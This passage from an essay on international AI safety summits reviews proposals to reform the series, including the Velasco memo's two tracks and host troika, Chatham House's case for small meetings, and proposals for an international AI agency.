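Velasco and colleagues give the most favourable assessment of the summits in a 2025 memo, crediting the series with filling a gap left by other forums, meeting regularly without a formal structure, and getting governments and companies to act. Because the summits were held regularly, promises made at one came due at the next, as with the safety frameworks. Several of the memo's authors have a stake in the series, since de Zoete helped organise the first summit and Bengio chairs the report it commissioned.

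They nevertheless wanted to make the series less dependent on each host. Their main proposals were:

- Each summit would have two tracks. Countries with advanced AI or relevant expertise would discuss its governance in the first, with leading companies taking part, perhaps as observers. A wider group would discuss AI in the public interest in the second.
- The previous, current and next hosts would coordinate the agenda as a "troika", and participants would choose hosts two years ahead.
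- A small permanent team would keep records and support each host.
- Ministers and technical experts would meet between the annual summits to check progress on earlier promises.

The two tracks would have prevented the New Delhi summit from dropping frontier risk altogether, provided the first track's members still wanted to discuss it. The memo lists the United States, China, Britain, France and India among the possible members. By 2026 these countries had very different priorities, and any one of them could have objected to strong language. The evidence for holding meetings between summits is stronger, because they resemble the ministerial meetings that seem to improve compliance in the G20. De Zoete wanted to go further after Paris and hold a summit every six months, because companies were releasing new models every quarter.

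In their July 2026 update, Velasco and colleagues found that participation had grown but that the summits' informal structure still limited their effect on policy. They renewed most of their proposals and warned that wider public engagement should not detract from work on frontier AI.

Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026), published during the New Delhi summit, argues that the event had too many participants and too many agendas to produce a meaningful agreement on governance. It suggests that smaller meetings of experts or neighbouring countries could develop and test solutions, which governments could later adopt more widely at a large summit. Its examples include work on technical standards and an attempt by civil-society groups to agree on "red lines" for unacceptable risks. Countries such as Singapore, Brazil and Switzerland could champion the results.

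Chatham House and Velasco's group agree that a crowded summit is a bad place to negotiate rules for frontier AI, but they disagree about whether the smaller group should meet within the summit series or outside it. Meeting within the series would give it a fixed date and the attention of leaders, but its agenda would then depend on a host that wanted investment or prestige.

In autumn 2026, Macron's meeting of about 50 participants reached a far more detailed agreement on evaluating frontier models than the New Delhi summit had, which gives some support to Chatham House's case for small meetings. But even a small meeting needs the countries whose companies build the models to be willing to sign. The United States and China did not sign, and Chatham House itself calls many governance efforts without them a "non-starter".

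Others have proposed new institutions. In *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet called the Paris summit a setback for managing AI risk. They supported the two tracks but suggested a new forum if that approach failed, modelled on a 1955 conference in Geneva where scientists from rival states shared knowledge about civilian nuclear power. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed an international AI agency that could grow out of the summits and the network of safety institutes. The agency would monitor national rules, and countries that fell short of its standards could lose access to advanced chips. That threat would give governments a strong reason to comply, which no summit text has done, but the scheme would depend on the few countries that control the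 chip supply.

Velasco and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that sustained political will would matter more than any particular design. Some of their proposed reforms require little political will. Hosts are known through 2028, so India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates could form a troika before the Geneva summit without a treaty or a new budget.
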